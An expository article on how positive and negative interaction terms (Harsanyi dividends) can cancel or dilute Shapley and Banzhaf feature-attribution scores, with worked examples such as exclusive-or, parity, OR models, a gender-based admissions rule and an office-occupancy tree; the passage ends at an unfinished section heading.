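# How Positive and Negative Interaction Terms Cancel and Hide a Feature's Importance in Shapley and Banzhaf Scores

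## Feature scores as sums of interaction terms

Feature-attribution methods explain a single output of a predictive model. For example, a bank's model might compute a credit score from an applicant's income, age and debts. A feature-attribution method then gives each of those features a number meant to express how much it contributed to the credit score. Many of these methods use formulas from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lloyd Shapley introduced one rule for dividing the payoff, the Shapley value, in the early 1950s. Another, the Banzhaf value, grew out of John Banzhaf's work on weighted voting in the 1960s. The Shapley value is much better known in machine learning, mostly through a method called SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations).

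The Shapley and Banzhaf rules both split the model's output into terms, one for each set of features. A feature's score is a weighted sum of the terms for the sets that contain it. Positive and negative terms can cancel in this sum, so a feature with large terms of both signs can score near zero even though switching it on or off changes the output a great deal.

### From a model to a game

For a model f and one input x, the features are the players. A coalition is a set S of features that are on, meaning they keep their values from x, while all other features are off. With n features there are 2^n coalitions, from the empty set ∅ to the full set N. A value function, or game, v gives the model's output v(S) when only the features in S are on.

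Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a feature that is "off" needs a substitute value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) distinguishes several ways of supplying one. The simplest is a baseline, a single reference input such as all zeros or the average applicant. Features in S take their values from x, the others take theirs from the baseline, and v(S) is the model's output on this hybrid. Another is to use background data by drawing many reference inputs from a distribution, usually the training set, building a hybrid with each, and averaging the outputs.

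A conditional version averages the model only over inputs that agree with x on the features in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this matches the background-data version only when the features are independent of one another. The difference can be large. Sundararajan and Najmi give a toy model that computes y² and ignores its other feature, x. In their data, x equals 5 only when y does too, so fixing x at 5 also fixes y at 5, and they find that x receives half of the credit for the prediction. With a baseline or background data, x would receive no credit, because changing a feature that the model ignores never changes the output.

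The model's output with every feature off is rarely zero. With background data, it is the model's average prediction, so the usual game-theory assumption that v(∅) = 0 fails, as *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) fixes this by subtracting the all-off output from every v(S), which makes v(∅) = 0 and v(N) the difference between the prediction and the all-off output. The subtraction doesn't change the Shapley or Banzhaf scores, because both use only differences between values of v.

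### Dividends

The value v(S) is cumulative. It includes whatever the features in S do one at a time, in pairs, in threes and so on. The Harsanyi dividend d(S), which John Harsanyi defined in 1963, is the part of v(S) that smaller subsets of S do not already account for. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, build it up step by step. For a single feature, d({i}) = v({i}). For a pair, subtract the two single dividends from v({i, j}). For any larger set, subtract the dividends of all its proper subsets. Written out in full, this gives

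$$d(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The term for S has a plus sign, the terms for subsets with one fewer feature have a minus sign, and the signs keep alternating as subsets shrink, down to the empty set.

Adding up the dividends of all subsets of S gives back v(S). The proof takes two lines, and *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) has a version of it. Substitute the definition and collect the terms that involve each v(R):

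$$\sum_{T\subseteq S}d(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq S}v(R)\sum_{R\subseteq T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}=\sum_{R\subseteq S}v(R)\,(1-1)^{|S|-|R|}=v(S).$$

The middle step works because a non-empty set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size. For any proper subset R of S, the signs therefore sum to zero, so only the R = S term remains. The dividends are also the only numbers with this property (*Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, 2026), so a game and its list of dividends contain the same information.

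The smallest useful example is a model that computes the AND of two binary features, so it outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0).

| Coalition S | Hybrid input | v(S) | d(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0) | 0 | v({1}) − v(∅) = 0 − 0 = 0 |
| {2} | (0, 1) | 0 | v({2}) − v(∅) = 0 − 0 = 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1) | 1 | v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

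Neither feature has any effect alone, so the only non-zero dividend is the pair's, which is +1. The dividends sum to v({1, 2}) = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, as they should.

A dividend d(T) counts towards v(S) exactly when S contains every feature in T, which is why *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes each dividend as an AND relationship among the features in its set. Any game is a sum of these ANDs, each weighted by its dividend, which can be positive or negative.

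What a negative weight means is easiest to see for a pair. Rearranging the definition gives

$$d(\{1,2\})=\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]-\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big],$$

which is the effect of switching on feature 1 when feature 2 is on, minus its effect when feature 2 is off. (*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists the general form of this rule for sets of any size.) A negative dividend for the pair means that feature 1 raises the output by less, or lowers it by more, once feature 2 is present. It does not mean that either feature is unimportant.

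### Two scores, each in two forms

The textbook definitions of both scores do not mention dividends. They start from marginal contributions. The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the output when i is switched on and everything else stays put. A feature has 2^(n−1) of these, one for each coalition of the other features, and each score is an average of them:

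$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p(S)\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, with p(S) = 1/2^(n−1). The Shapley value uses p(S) = |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which gives each coalition size the same total weight and splits it evenly among the coalitions of that size. With three features, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions and 1/3 for the pair, while the Banzhaf weight is 1/4 for each of the four coalitions. The Shapley value is also the average amount that feature i adds when the features are switched on one at a time in a random order.

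A marginal contribution is itself a sum of dividends. Write v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) as sums over subsets and subtract. Every subset without i appears in both sums and drops out, which leaves

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}d(T\cup\{i\}).$$

In the AND model, feature 1's marginal contribution to the empty coalition is d({1}) = 0, and its marginal contribution to {2} is d({1}) + d({1, 2}) = 1.

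It remains to count how often each dividend turns up in the average. Suppose that T contains i. Then d(T) is part of i's marginal contribution only when all the other members of T are already on. In a random order this requires i to come last among the members of T, which has probability 1/|T|. For the Banzhaf value, picking a coalition at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the other features, and all |T| − 1 partners come up "on" with probability 1/2^(|T|−1). So

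$$\text{Shapley}_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{d(S)}{|S|},\qquad \text{Banzhaf}_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{d(S)}{2^{|S|-1}}.$$

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features in its set. The Banzhaf value gives every member a share that shrinks faster as the set grows. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, tabulate both sets of weights, of which the first few are these:

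| Features in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley weight | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf weight | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

For an AND of two features, both scores give each feature 1/2, which is the average of its marginal contributions, 0 and 1, and also half of the single dividend, +1. The scores can differ once there are three features. An AND of three features has one dividend, +1, for the whole set, and each feature gets 1/3 from the Shapley value and 1/4 from the Banzhaf value.

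The weights depend on a set only through its size, or order, so it helps to group the terms that way. A feature's order total for order k is the sum of all dividends of sets of k features that include it. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, a method for explaining models that read graphs such as molecules, in effect compute scores from these totals. They recover a polynomial for each feature whose coefficients are its order totals, and they integrate it from 0 to 1, which is where the factors 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on come from. (The same polynomial evaluated at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value.)

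Shapley and Banzhaf scores are semivalues, a class of scores that average a feature's marginal contributions with non-negative weights that depend only on coalition size.

### The axioms, and what a zero leaves open

Users of the Shapley value usually justify it by four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N), the full gap between the prediction and the reference. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two games to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither. The null-feature axiom requires a score of zero for any feature whose marginal contribution is zero for every coalition. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The Banzhaf value satisfies every one except efficiency. In the three-way AND, for example, its scores add up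 to 3/4, while v(N) is 1. People still use it, partly because it has computational advantages for tree models and often ranks features much as the Shapley value does, as *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes.

Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that these axioms about the game v constrain only the step from v to the scores. The axioms don't help in choosing v, which Il Idrissi and colleagues regard as the more important choice. "Null" therefore means null in the game. Even a feature that the model relies on heavily is null for an input where its value equals the baseline's, because switching it on changes nothing.

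A feature i is null exactly when every set containing it has a dividend of zero. If those dividends are all zero, then so is every marginal contribution of i, because each one is a sum of them. Conversely, if every marginal contribution of i is zero, then d({i}) = 0, because d({i}) is its contribution to the empty coalition. Its contribution to {j} is d({i}) + d({i, j}), so d({i, j}) = 0 too, and the same reasoning applies to larger sets in order of size.

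This explains why a null feature scores zero, since any weighted sum of zeros is zero. But the axiom does not imply that a feature with a score of zero is null, because nonzero terms can also sum to zero. This can happen with any linear score when there are at least two features. Hiraki and colleagues also state the property in one direction only, as a condition on v followed by a consequence for the score.

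*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample with three features, in which v(S) is 1 when S is {1} or {2, 3}, and 0 for every other coalition. Switching on feature 1 raises the value by 1 when nothing else is on, lowers it by 1 when features 2 and 3 are both on, and has no effect in the other two cases. Both non-zero contributions have a Shapley weight of 1/3, so the score is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The dividends give the same result. Feature 1 has a dividend of +1 on its own, −1 with feature 2, −1 with feature 3, and 0 for all three together. Its order totals are therefore 1, −2 and 0, which give a Shapley score of 1 − 2/2 + 0 = 0. Features 2 and 3 also score zero, and the Banzhaf value is zero for all three features. These are the same scores as in a game where v is zero everywhere, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two games.

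Cancellation occurs when a feature's positive and negative marginal contributions offset each other in its score. Some loss of information is hard to avoid when n scores summarize 2^n coalition values. With ten features, each score adds up 512 dividends, so a zero could mean that all 512 are zero or that large positive and negative ones cancel out. This raises the question of when a non-null feature scores zero and how to detect it.

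## Exclusive-or models: large effects and a score of zero

The smallest model in which every feature matters and still scores zero is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A corridor light with a switch at each end works this way. Flipping either input always changes the output, so no model whose output must stay between 0 and 1 can depend more strongly on its inputs.

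### Two features

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), as in the AND example.

| Coalition S | Hybrid input | v(S) | d(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| {2} | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 |

Each feature raises the output by 1 on its own. If the two effects added up, the output with both features on would be 2, but it is 0, so the pair's dividend is −2.

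Feature 1 has two marginal contributions. Switching it on takes the output from 0 to 1 when feature 2 is off, a contribution of +1, and from 1 to 0 when feature 2 is on, a contribution of −1. With two features, Shapley and Banzhaf both give each contribution a weight of 1/2, so both scores are (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Adding feature 1's own dividend of 1 to half of the pair's dividend of −2 also gives 0. The same calculations give feature 2 a score of 0.

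This zero follows from the efficiency and symmetry axioms. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so efficiency requires the two scores to add up to 0. The features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires the scores to be equal. Any scoring rule that satisfies both axioms, including Shapley, must therefore give each feature a score of 0.

The input (0, 0) gets the same two scores, although there both features equal the baseline and so are null.

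Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found the same thing with another attribution method, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope in each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. They applied it to a neural network that represents exclusive-or, with a baseline of zeros, and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) got identical attributions. This is because exclusive-or can be written as the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, whose slope in x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. The slope falls steadily from +1 to −1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the second half of the path cancels the first. Janizek and colleagues could tell the two inputs apart only with a method that also scores pairs of features, which gave a negative interaction at (1, 1).

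### An admissions rule that uses gender

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, give an example where a zero could do some harm. They imagine an algorithm that makes university admissions decisions from nothing but an applicant's gender g and department d. Male applicants have g = −1 and all others have g = 1. There are two departments, d = 1 and d = −1. The algorithm computes

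$$f(g,d)=g+d-2dg$$

and admits the applicant if the result is above zero, which happens only when g and d have opposite signs. This is the exclusive-or polynomial again, with inputs of −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1.

The example applicant is (1, 1), for whom f = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, a rejection. The calculation here uses background data rather than a single baseline, and assumes that g and d both average zero. With both features off, the average output is 0. With only gender on, it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, because the two terms that contain d average to zero. With only the department on, it is 1 for the same reason, and with both on it is f(1, 1) = 0. These are the four values from the exclusive-or table, so the dividends are again +1, +1 and −2, and gender scores 0.

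(Strictly speaking, means of zero are not quite enough. The average output with both features off is −2 times the average of the product dg, so it is 0 only if gender and department are uncorrelated among the background applicants. If that product averages c instead, both features score c. The example seems to take c = 0 for granted.)

The same calculation for the other three kinds of applicant makes the example more striking.

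| Applicant (g, d) | f | Decision | Gender's contribution with department off | Gender's contribution with department on | Gender's score | Department's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | reject | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | admit | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | admit | +1 | +3 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | reject | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

In department 1, the algorithm admits every man and rejects everybody else, yet gender scores 0 for every applicant there. An auditor with only that department's scores would find no sign that the algorithm used gender. In the other department, where the algorithm rejects the men, gender scores 2 or −2. So an audit of both departments would catch the problem, but a rejected applicant in department 1 who asked for an explanation of her rejection would see a score of 0 for gender.

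Kumar and colleagues use the example to motivate a separate warning number, the Shapley residual, which in this case is not zero.

### An office-occupancy model

Besides the invented admissions rule, the same paper has an example with real data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Occupancy Detection* dataset contains 20,560 records of light, temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide in an office room. The task is to predict whether anybody was in the room. The true answers come from photographs taken every minute.

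Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree on 75% of the records. The tree had a maximum depth of 3, so each prediction required at most three tests, and it used only two features, the light level and the hour of the day. On the remaining records, its ROC-AUC was 0.991, meaning it ranked a random occupied record above a random empty one about 99% of the time. They then calculated Shapley values for 1,000 of the test records, using 50 other test records as background data.

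At most light levels, the tree predicts much the same value whatever the hour. At 320 lux, though, the prediction is high at some hours and low at others. The paper gives all four values of the game for a record with 320 lux at hour 10. The dividends follow from the usual definition, which Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) write out for games that average over background data in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*.

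| Features on | Average predicted probability that the room is occupied | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | .24 | – |
| light | .40 | .40 − .24 = +.16 |
| hour | .25 | .25 − .24 = +.01 |
| light and hour | .01 | .01 − .40 − .25 + .24 = −.40 |

Light's score is its own dividend plus half of the pair's, which is .16 − .20 = −.04. Averaging light's marginal contributions gives the same number. When the hour is not fixed, a light level of 320 raises the predicted probability from .24 to .40. With the hour fixed at 10, it lowers the probability from .25 to .01. The average of +.16 and −.24 is −.04.

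The hour scores .01 − .20 = −.19, and the two scores add up to −.23, the whole drop from .24 to .01. The hour on its own barely moves the prediction (+.01), and nearly all of its score is its half of the −.40 interaction between the two features. Light gets the same −.20, but its own effect of +.16 cancels most of it. Anyone who compared only the scores, −.04 and −.19, would probably miss this and conclude that the hour was responsible for the prediction and that light hardly mattered.

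The paper's running text puts the prediction for these records at .25, but its diagram of the game puts it at .01. I think .01 is correct. With .25, light's contributions would be +.16 and 0, so its score would be +.08 and nothing would cancel. The changes marked in the diagram (+.16, −.24, +.01 and −.39) also fit only a prediction of .01.

It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. The records near 320 lux form one cluster in one small model. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) discuss cancellation in a causal version of the Shapley value as a limit on what a score of zero can establish. They do not claim that it is common, and they know of no work on causal Shapley values that shows it is.

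### Parity: the same model with more features

Parity extends exclusive-or to n binary features. The output is 1 when an odd number of features are 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, v(S) is therefore 1 for coalitions of odd size and 0 for those of even size, so v(S) = (1 − (−1)^|S|)/2.

To get the dividends, put this into the definition. The constant 1/2 drops out for any non-empty set, because the alternating signs add up to zero. In the other part, the two sign factors multiply to (−1)^|S| for every subset T, and there are 2^|S| subsets. So

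$$d(S)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}(-1)^{|T|}=-\frac{1}{2}(-1)^{|S|}\,2^{|S|}=(-2)^{|S|-1}.$$

Single features have a dividend of 1, pairs −2, triples 4, and sets of four −8. The sign flips and the size doubles with each extra feature.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) provide a shortcut to the same formula in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*. They use the Fourier transform, which writes a game as a weighted sum of functions that are each +1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of the features in some set are present. The parity model has only two terms: a constant with weight 1/2 and the function for the full set with weight −1/2. Their conversion formula gives d(S) as (−2)^|S| times the sum of the weights for all sets that contain S. For a non-empty S, that sum is −1/2, so d(S) is again (−2)^(|S|−1).

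The scores are easiest to find from the marginal contributions. Switching on a feature raises the output by 1 if an even number of other features are on, and lowers it by 1 if an odd number are on. The Shapley value gives each coalition size, from 0 to n − 1, a total weight of 1/n. Hence

$$\text{Shapley}_i=\frac{1}{n}\big(1-1+1-\cdots\pm 1\big)=\begin{cases}1/n & \text{if } n \text{ is odd,}\\ 0 & \text{if } n \text{ is even.}\end{cases}$$

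The bracket has n terms, so one +1 is left over when n is odd. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. When n is at least 2, exactly half of the coalitions of the other features have an even size, so the contributions of +1 and −1 cancel and the Banzhaf value is 0.

The dividends in these sums can be grouped by order. In four-bit parity, for example, each feature belongs to three pairs, whose dividends add up to 3 × (−2) = −6. In the Shapley value, each pair's dividend is split equally between its two features, so the pairs contribute −3 to each feature's score. Dividends of the other orders are split equally in the same way.

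| Model | Score | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit parity | Shapley | 1 | −2 | 4/3 | – | 1/3 |
| Three-bit parity | Banzhaf | 1 | −2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Four-bit parity | Shapley | 1 | −3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Four-bit parity | Banzhaf | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The terms grow quickly as features are added. With ten features, the positive Shapley terms for one feature add up to about 1,476 and the negative ones to about −1,476. The output stays between 0 and 1, so flipping the feature never changes it by more than 1. Large cancellation between dividends therefore does not mean that the feature has an equally large effect.

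A feature's Shapley value in a parity model is 1/n when n is odd and 0 when n is even, although each feature plays the same role in every parity model. The polynomial that Heidari and Rabusseau use to compute scores helps explain why. For parity, it is (1 − 2t)^(n−1), the average marginal contribution of a feature when each of the others is independently on with probability t. At t = 0, all the others are off and the contribution is +1. At t = 1/2, the average is 0, which is the Banzhaf value. At t = 1, all the others are on, and the contribution is +1 if n is odd and −1 if n is even. The Shapley value is the average of the polynomial over all t from 0 to 1. For even n, the negative half cancels the positive half. For odd n, the polynomial is never negative, and its average is 1/n.

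In three-bit parity, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/3, the same as in a three-way AND, even though each parity feature lowers the output for half of the coalitions and an AND feature never does. The positive and negative effects cancel only partially, and a reader who sees a score of 1/3 would have no reason to suspect any cancellation. The Banzhaf value does distinguish the two models (0 for parity and 1/4 for AND), but it gives zero to parity features even though they change the output every time.

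All of these dividends depend on the baseline of zeros. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) instead studies three-bit parity with background data in which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average output stays at 1/2 until all three bits are fixed. The paper also shows that scores for pairs of features have their own problems on this model.

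### What the zero means

A zero in these models means that the feature has no consistent direction. Switching on a feature in a parity model always moves the output by 1, but whether it moves up or down depends on the other features. Averaged with the weights of the score, the ups and downs come to nothing. If we ignored the signs and averaged only the sizes of the changes, every feature would get a 1. (Computer scientists call that average the feature's influence.)

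Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, show that a feature's Banzhaf value is exactly the slope of a straight-line fit. The fit uses least squares over the game's values for all 2^n ways of switching the features on and off, with a constant and that feature's on/off status as the only terms. In two-feature exclusive-or, the output averages 1/2 whether feature 1 is on or off, so the best line is flat. The flat line correctly gives the average effect of switching feature 1 on, but it describes the model very poorly because it predicts 1/2 everywhere and is wrong by 1/2 every time.

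The same pattern is familiar in statistics. Raskutti and colleagues point out that if two bits are independent fair coin flips and the outcome is their exclusive-or, the outcome is statistically independent of each bit on its own. Learning one bit doesn't help predict the outcome unless the other bit is already known, in which case it determines the outcome.

Whether the average direction is useful depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who has received a decision often wants to know what would have happened if one thing about them had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The answer is that feature's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other features. In exclusive-or at (1, 1), this contribution is −1, so returning either feature to its baseline value would raise the output from 0 to 1. With n features, the Shapley value gives this contribution a weight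 of only 1/n, and the Banzhaf value gives it 1/2^(n−1). For ten features, those weights are 1/10 and 1/512.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, who gave the admissions example, had made this objection a year earlier in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They treat each marginal contribution as a separate comparison, which measures the difference a feature makes to one particular set of others. They doubt that averaging these comparisons gives a sensible summary, because people usually care about some of them much more than others. Averaging works especially badly for exclusive-or, because feature 1's marginal contributions are +1 and −1, and their average, 0, matches neither.

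## Redundant features: scores that shrink but do not reach zero

An OR model outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1. For example, a building may have ten smoke detectors, any of which can set off the siren. Once one has gone off, the rest make no difference. Redundant features like these can have very small scores, but for a different reason than features in exclusive-or models.

### OR models

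Take an OR of n features, with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. The empty coalition has value 0 and every other coalition has value 1. If the empty coalition had value 1 as well, the dividend of any non-empty set would be a sum of alternating signs, which is zero. Taking away the empty coalition's term, whose sign is (−1)^|S|, leaves

$$d(S)=0-(-1)^{|S|}=(-1)^{|S|+1}.$$

Single features have a dividend of +1, pairs −1, triples +1, and so on. The signs match those in the parity model, but the dividends here don't grow.

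The marginal contributions are much simpler. A feature adds 1 to the empty coalition and 0 to every other coalition, so each score is just the weight of the empty coalition:

$$\text{Shapley}_i=\frac{0!\,(n-1)!}{n!}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad \text{Banzhaf}_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}.$$

With ten features, the Shapley value is 0.1 and the Banzhaf value is about 0.002. The positive dividend terms in one feature's Shapley value add up to 51.2 and the negative ones to −51.1, which leaves 0.1. The feature never lowers the output, though someone who saw only those two totals might suspect that it pushes the output strongly in both directions.

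Dividends of opposite sign do not imply marginal contributions of opposite sign. Parity has both, and its scores are small because positive and negative contributions cancel. OR also has dividends of opposite sign, but its marginal contributions are never negative. Its scores are small because of dilution: several features can do the same job, and a feature gets credit only when it arrives before all the others. The difference shows in a feature's average contribution when each of the others is on with probability t. In parity with an even number of features, this average turns negative past t = 1/2. In OR it is (1 − t)^(n−1), which shrinks towards zero as t increases but never turns negative.

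(Models that take the maximum of several inputs, or pass their sum through a curve that levels off, such as a sigmoid, can dilute scores in the same way. The alternating dividends are also partly a matter of notation, since a different set of terms can express an OR as a single OR interaction, a form that *Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation* (2024) uses.)

Different kinds of models can produce the same scores. In both a three-way AND and a three-way OR, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Yet a feature changes the AND's output only when both other features are on, and the OR's output only when both are off.

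### Why a monotone game has no false zeros

OR is a monotone game, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the value. In any monotone game, a Shapley or Banzhaf value of zero implies that the feature is null. Every marginal contribution is zero or positive, and both scores are weighted sums of these contributions with every weight above zero, so a single positive contribution would make the score positive. A score of zero therefore requires every contribution to be zero, which is the definition of a null feature.

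The Banzhaf value's first famous application relied on zeros of this kind. O'Donnell (2021) recounts that Banzhaf sued the Nassau County Board in New York after proving that its voting system gave some towns zero influence. Weighted voting is monotone, because an extra vote in favour never defeats a motion. A zero therefore meant that the town's vote could never change the outcome.

The proof uses only the contributions of the feature in question, so the rest of the game need not be monotone. Reshef, Kimelfeld and Livshits (2019) apply this to databases in *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value*, where the players are stored facts and the value is the answer to a yes-or-no query. Their example asks whether any student who is not a teaching assistant has registered for a course. Adding a registration can only change the answer from no to yes, and adding a record of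 a teaching assistant can only change it from yes to no. The record that Adam is a teaching assistant scores −3/28. The same record for David scores 0, and it is irrelevant to the answer because he has not registered for any courses.

A relevant fact can score zero when adding it makes the query true in some cases and false in others. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) constructs a query with several alternative conditions, some of them negated, in which a relevant fact's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both zero. The paper gives no such example for a query with only one set of conditions.

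A non-null feature in a monotone game can still score very low. If the game's only values are 0 and 1, the feature's Banzhaf value equals its influence, the average size of its contributions, because no contribution is negative. Bun (2022) proves the equivalent statement for Fourier coefficients in *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*. O'Donnell shows that a nonzero influence must be at least 1/2^(k−1) when no dividend has an order above k. Each feature in an OR of n features has exactly this minimum influence, with k = n. With ten features that is 1/512, which a chart with two decimal places would show as 0.00.

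### What counts as a large effect

A score of 0.002 for one of ten smoke detectors is not obviously wrong. The detector can set off the siren by itself, but removing it when all ten have gone off changes nothing. There are therefore at least two reasonable answers to how much this feature matters, and the averaged scores fall between them.

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) call the two extremes leave-one-in (the effect of switching a feature on alone) and leave-one-out (the effect of switching it on when all the others are on). For the small models so far, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the two effects are as follows.

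| Model | Leave-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of two | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| OR of two | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exclusive-or of two | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR of ten | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Leave-one-out is a semivalue that puts all its weight on the largest coalition and none on the others, so the proof above doesn't cover it. It gives 0 to every feature in an OR, even though OR is monotone and none of the features is null.

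The same problem arises in activation patching, where researchers copy internal activations from one run of a neural network into another and see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider two components that feed an OR gate. Copying either one from a working run into a corrupted run restores the output. Copying either one from a corrupted run into a working run changes nothing, so that experiment misses both components. For an AND gate, the second experiment finds both components and the first misses them.

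A real example of redundancy is the "backup head", a component of a language model that takes over when researchers disable the component that normally does the job. The backup is usually imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experiment still measured about 30% of the original component's effect.

Redundancy also hides features in ordinary datasets. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, predicted the quality of 6,496 wines from ten chemical measurements. In their game, the value of a set of features is the share of the variation in quality it can explain across the whole dataset, whereas the games above use the output for one input. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but its leave-one-out score was close to zero, mostly because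 volatile acidity carries much of the same information. If two predictors are perfectly collinear, both get a leave-one-out score of zero but the same positive Shapley score, as *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) points out.

Whether that positive number is desirable depends on the task. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) is about feature selection, which means keeping only the features a predictor needs. In its example, the first feature drives the second, the second drives the third, and the third drives the outcome, with some noise added at each step. Once the third feature is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. They still get positive Shapley values, 2/6 for the first and 5/6 for the second, compared with 11/6 for the third, because the second feature helps whenever the third is missing,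 and the first helps when both of the others are missing.

Zheng and Raskutti replace the average of the marginal contributions with their minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1. This works if a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. The AND model with a baseline of zeros breaks that condition. Each feature adds nothing alone and 1 once the other is on, so the minimum is 0 for both, even though the model outputs 1 only when both are on.

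### From adding up to cancelling out

A sum, an OR and an exclusive-or look like three separate kinds of model, but with two binary features they are all cases of

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-c\,x_1x_2.$$

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each feature has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −c, so each feature's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1 − c/2. Each feature's marginal contribution is 1 when the other feature is off and 1 − c when it is on.

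| c | Model | Contribution, other feature off | Contribution, other feature on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | partly redundant | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | partly opposed | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | exclusive-or | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Up to c = 1, the score falls only through dilution, because the second feature added contributes less than the first. Beyond c = 1, cancellation begins, because the second feature undoes part of the first's contribution. The score falls linearly throughout, so its slope does not change when cancellation begins. It reaches zero only at c = 2, when the second feature undoes the first's entire contribution.

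*A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* labels every negative pair dividend "redundancy". In the c-family, that label is fair up to c = 1 and misleading above it. Comparing the pair's dividend with the feature's own distinguishes the two cases. If a feature's own dividend is positive, its effect changes sign only when the pair's dividend is negative and larger in size. In the office-occupancy model, light had a dividend of +.16 and shared a dividend of −.40 with the hour, so the pair was clearly in opposition.

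With three features, the gap between the point where opposition starts and the point where the score reaches zero is wider. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley Values*, study a game in which each feature adds 1 but the full set of three gets an extra term, written here as −c. A feature then contributes 1 to the empty coalition, 1 to any single feature and 1 − c to the other two together. Opposition again starts when c passes 1, but the Shapley value, 1 − c/3, reaches zero only at c = 3, and the Banzhaf value, 1 − c/4, only at c = 4. At c = 2, each feature lowers the output by 1 when it is added last but still has a Shapley value of 1/3.

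### Copied features

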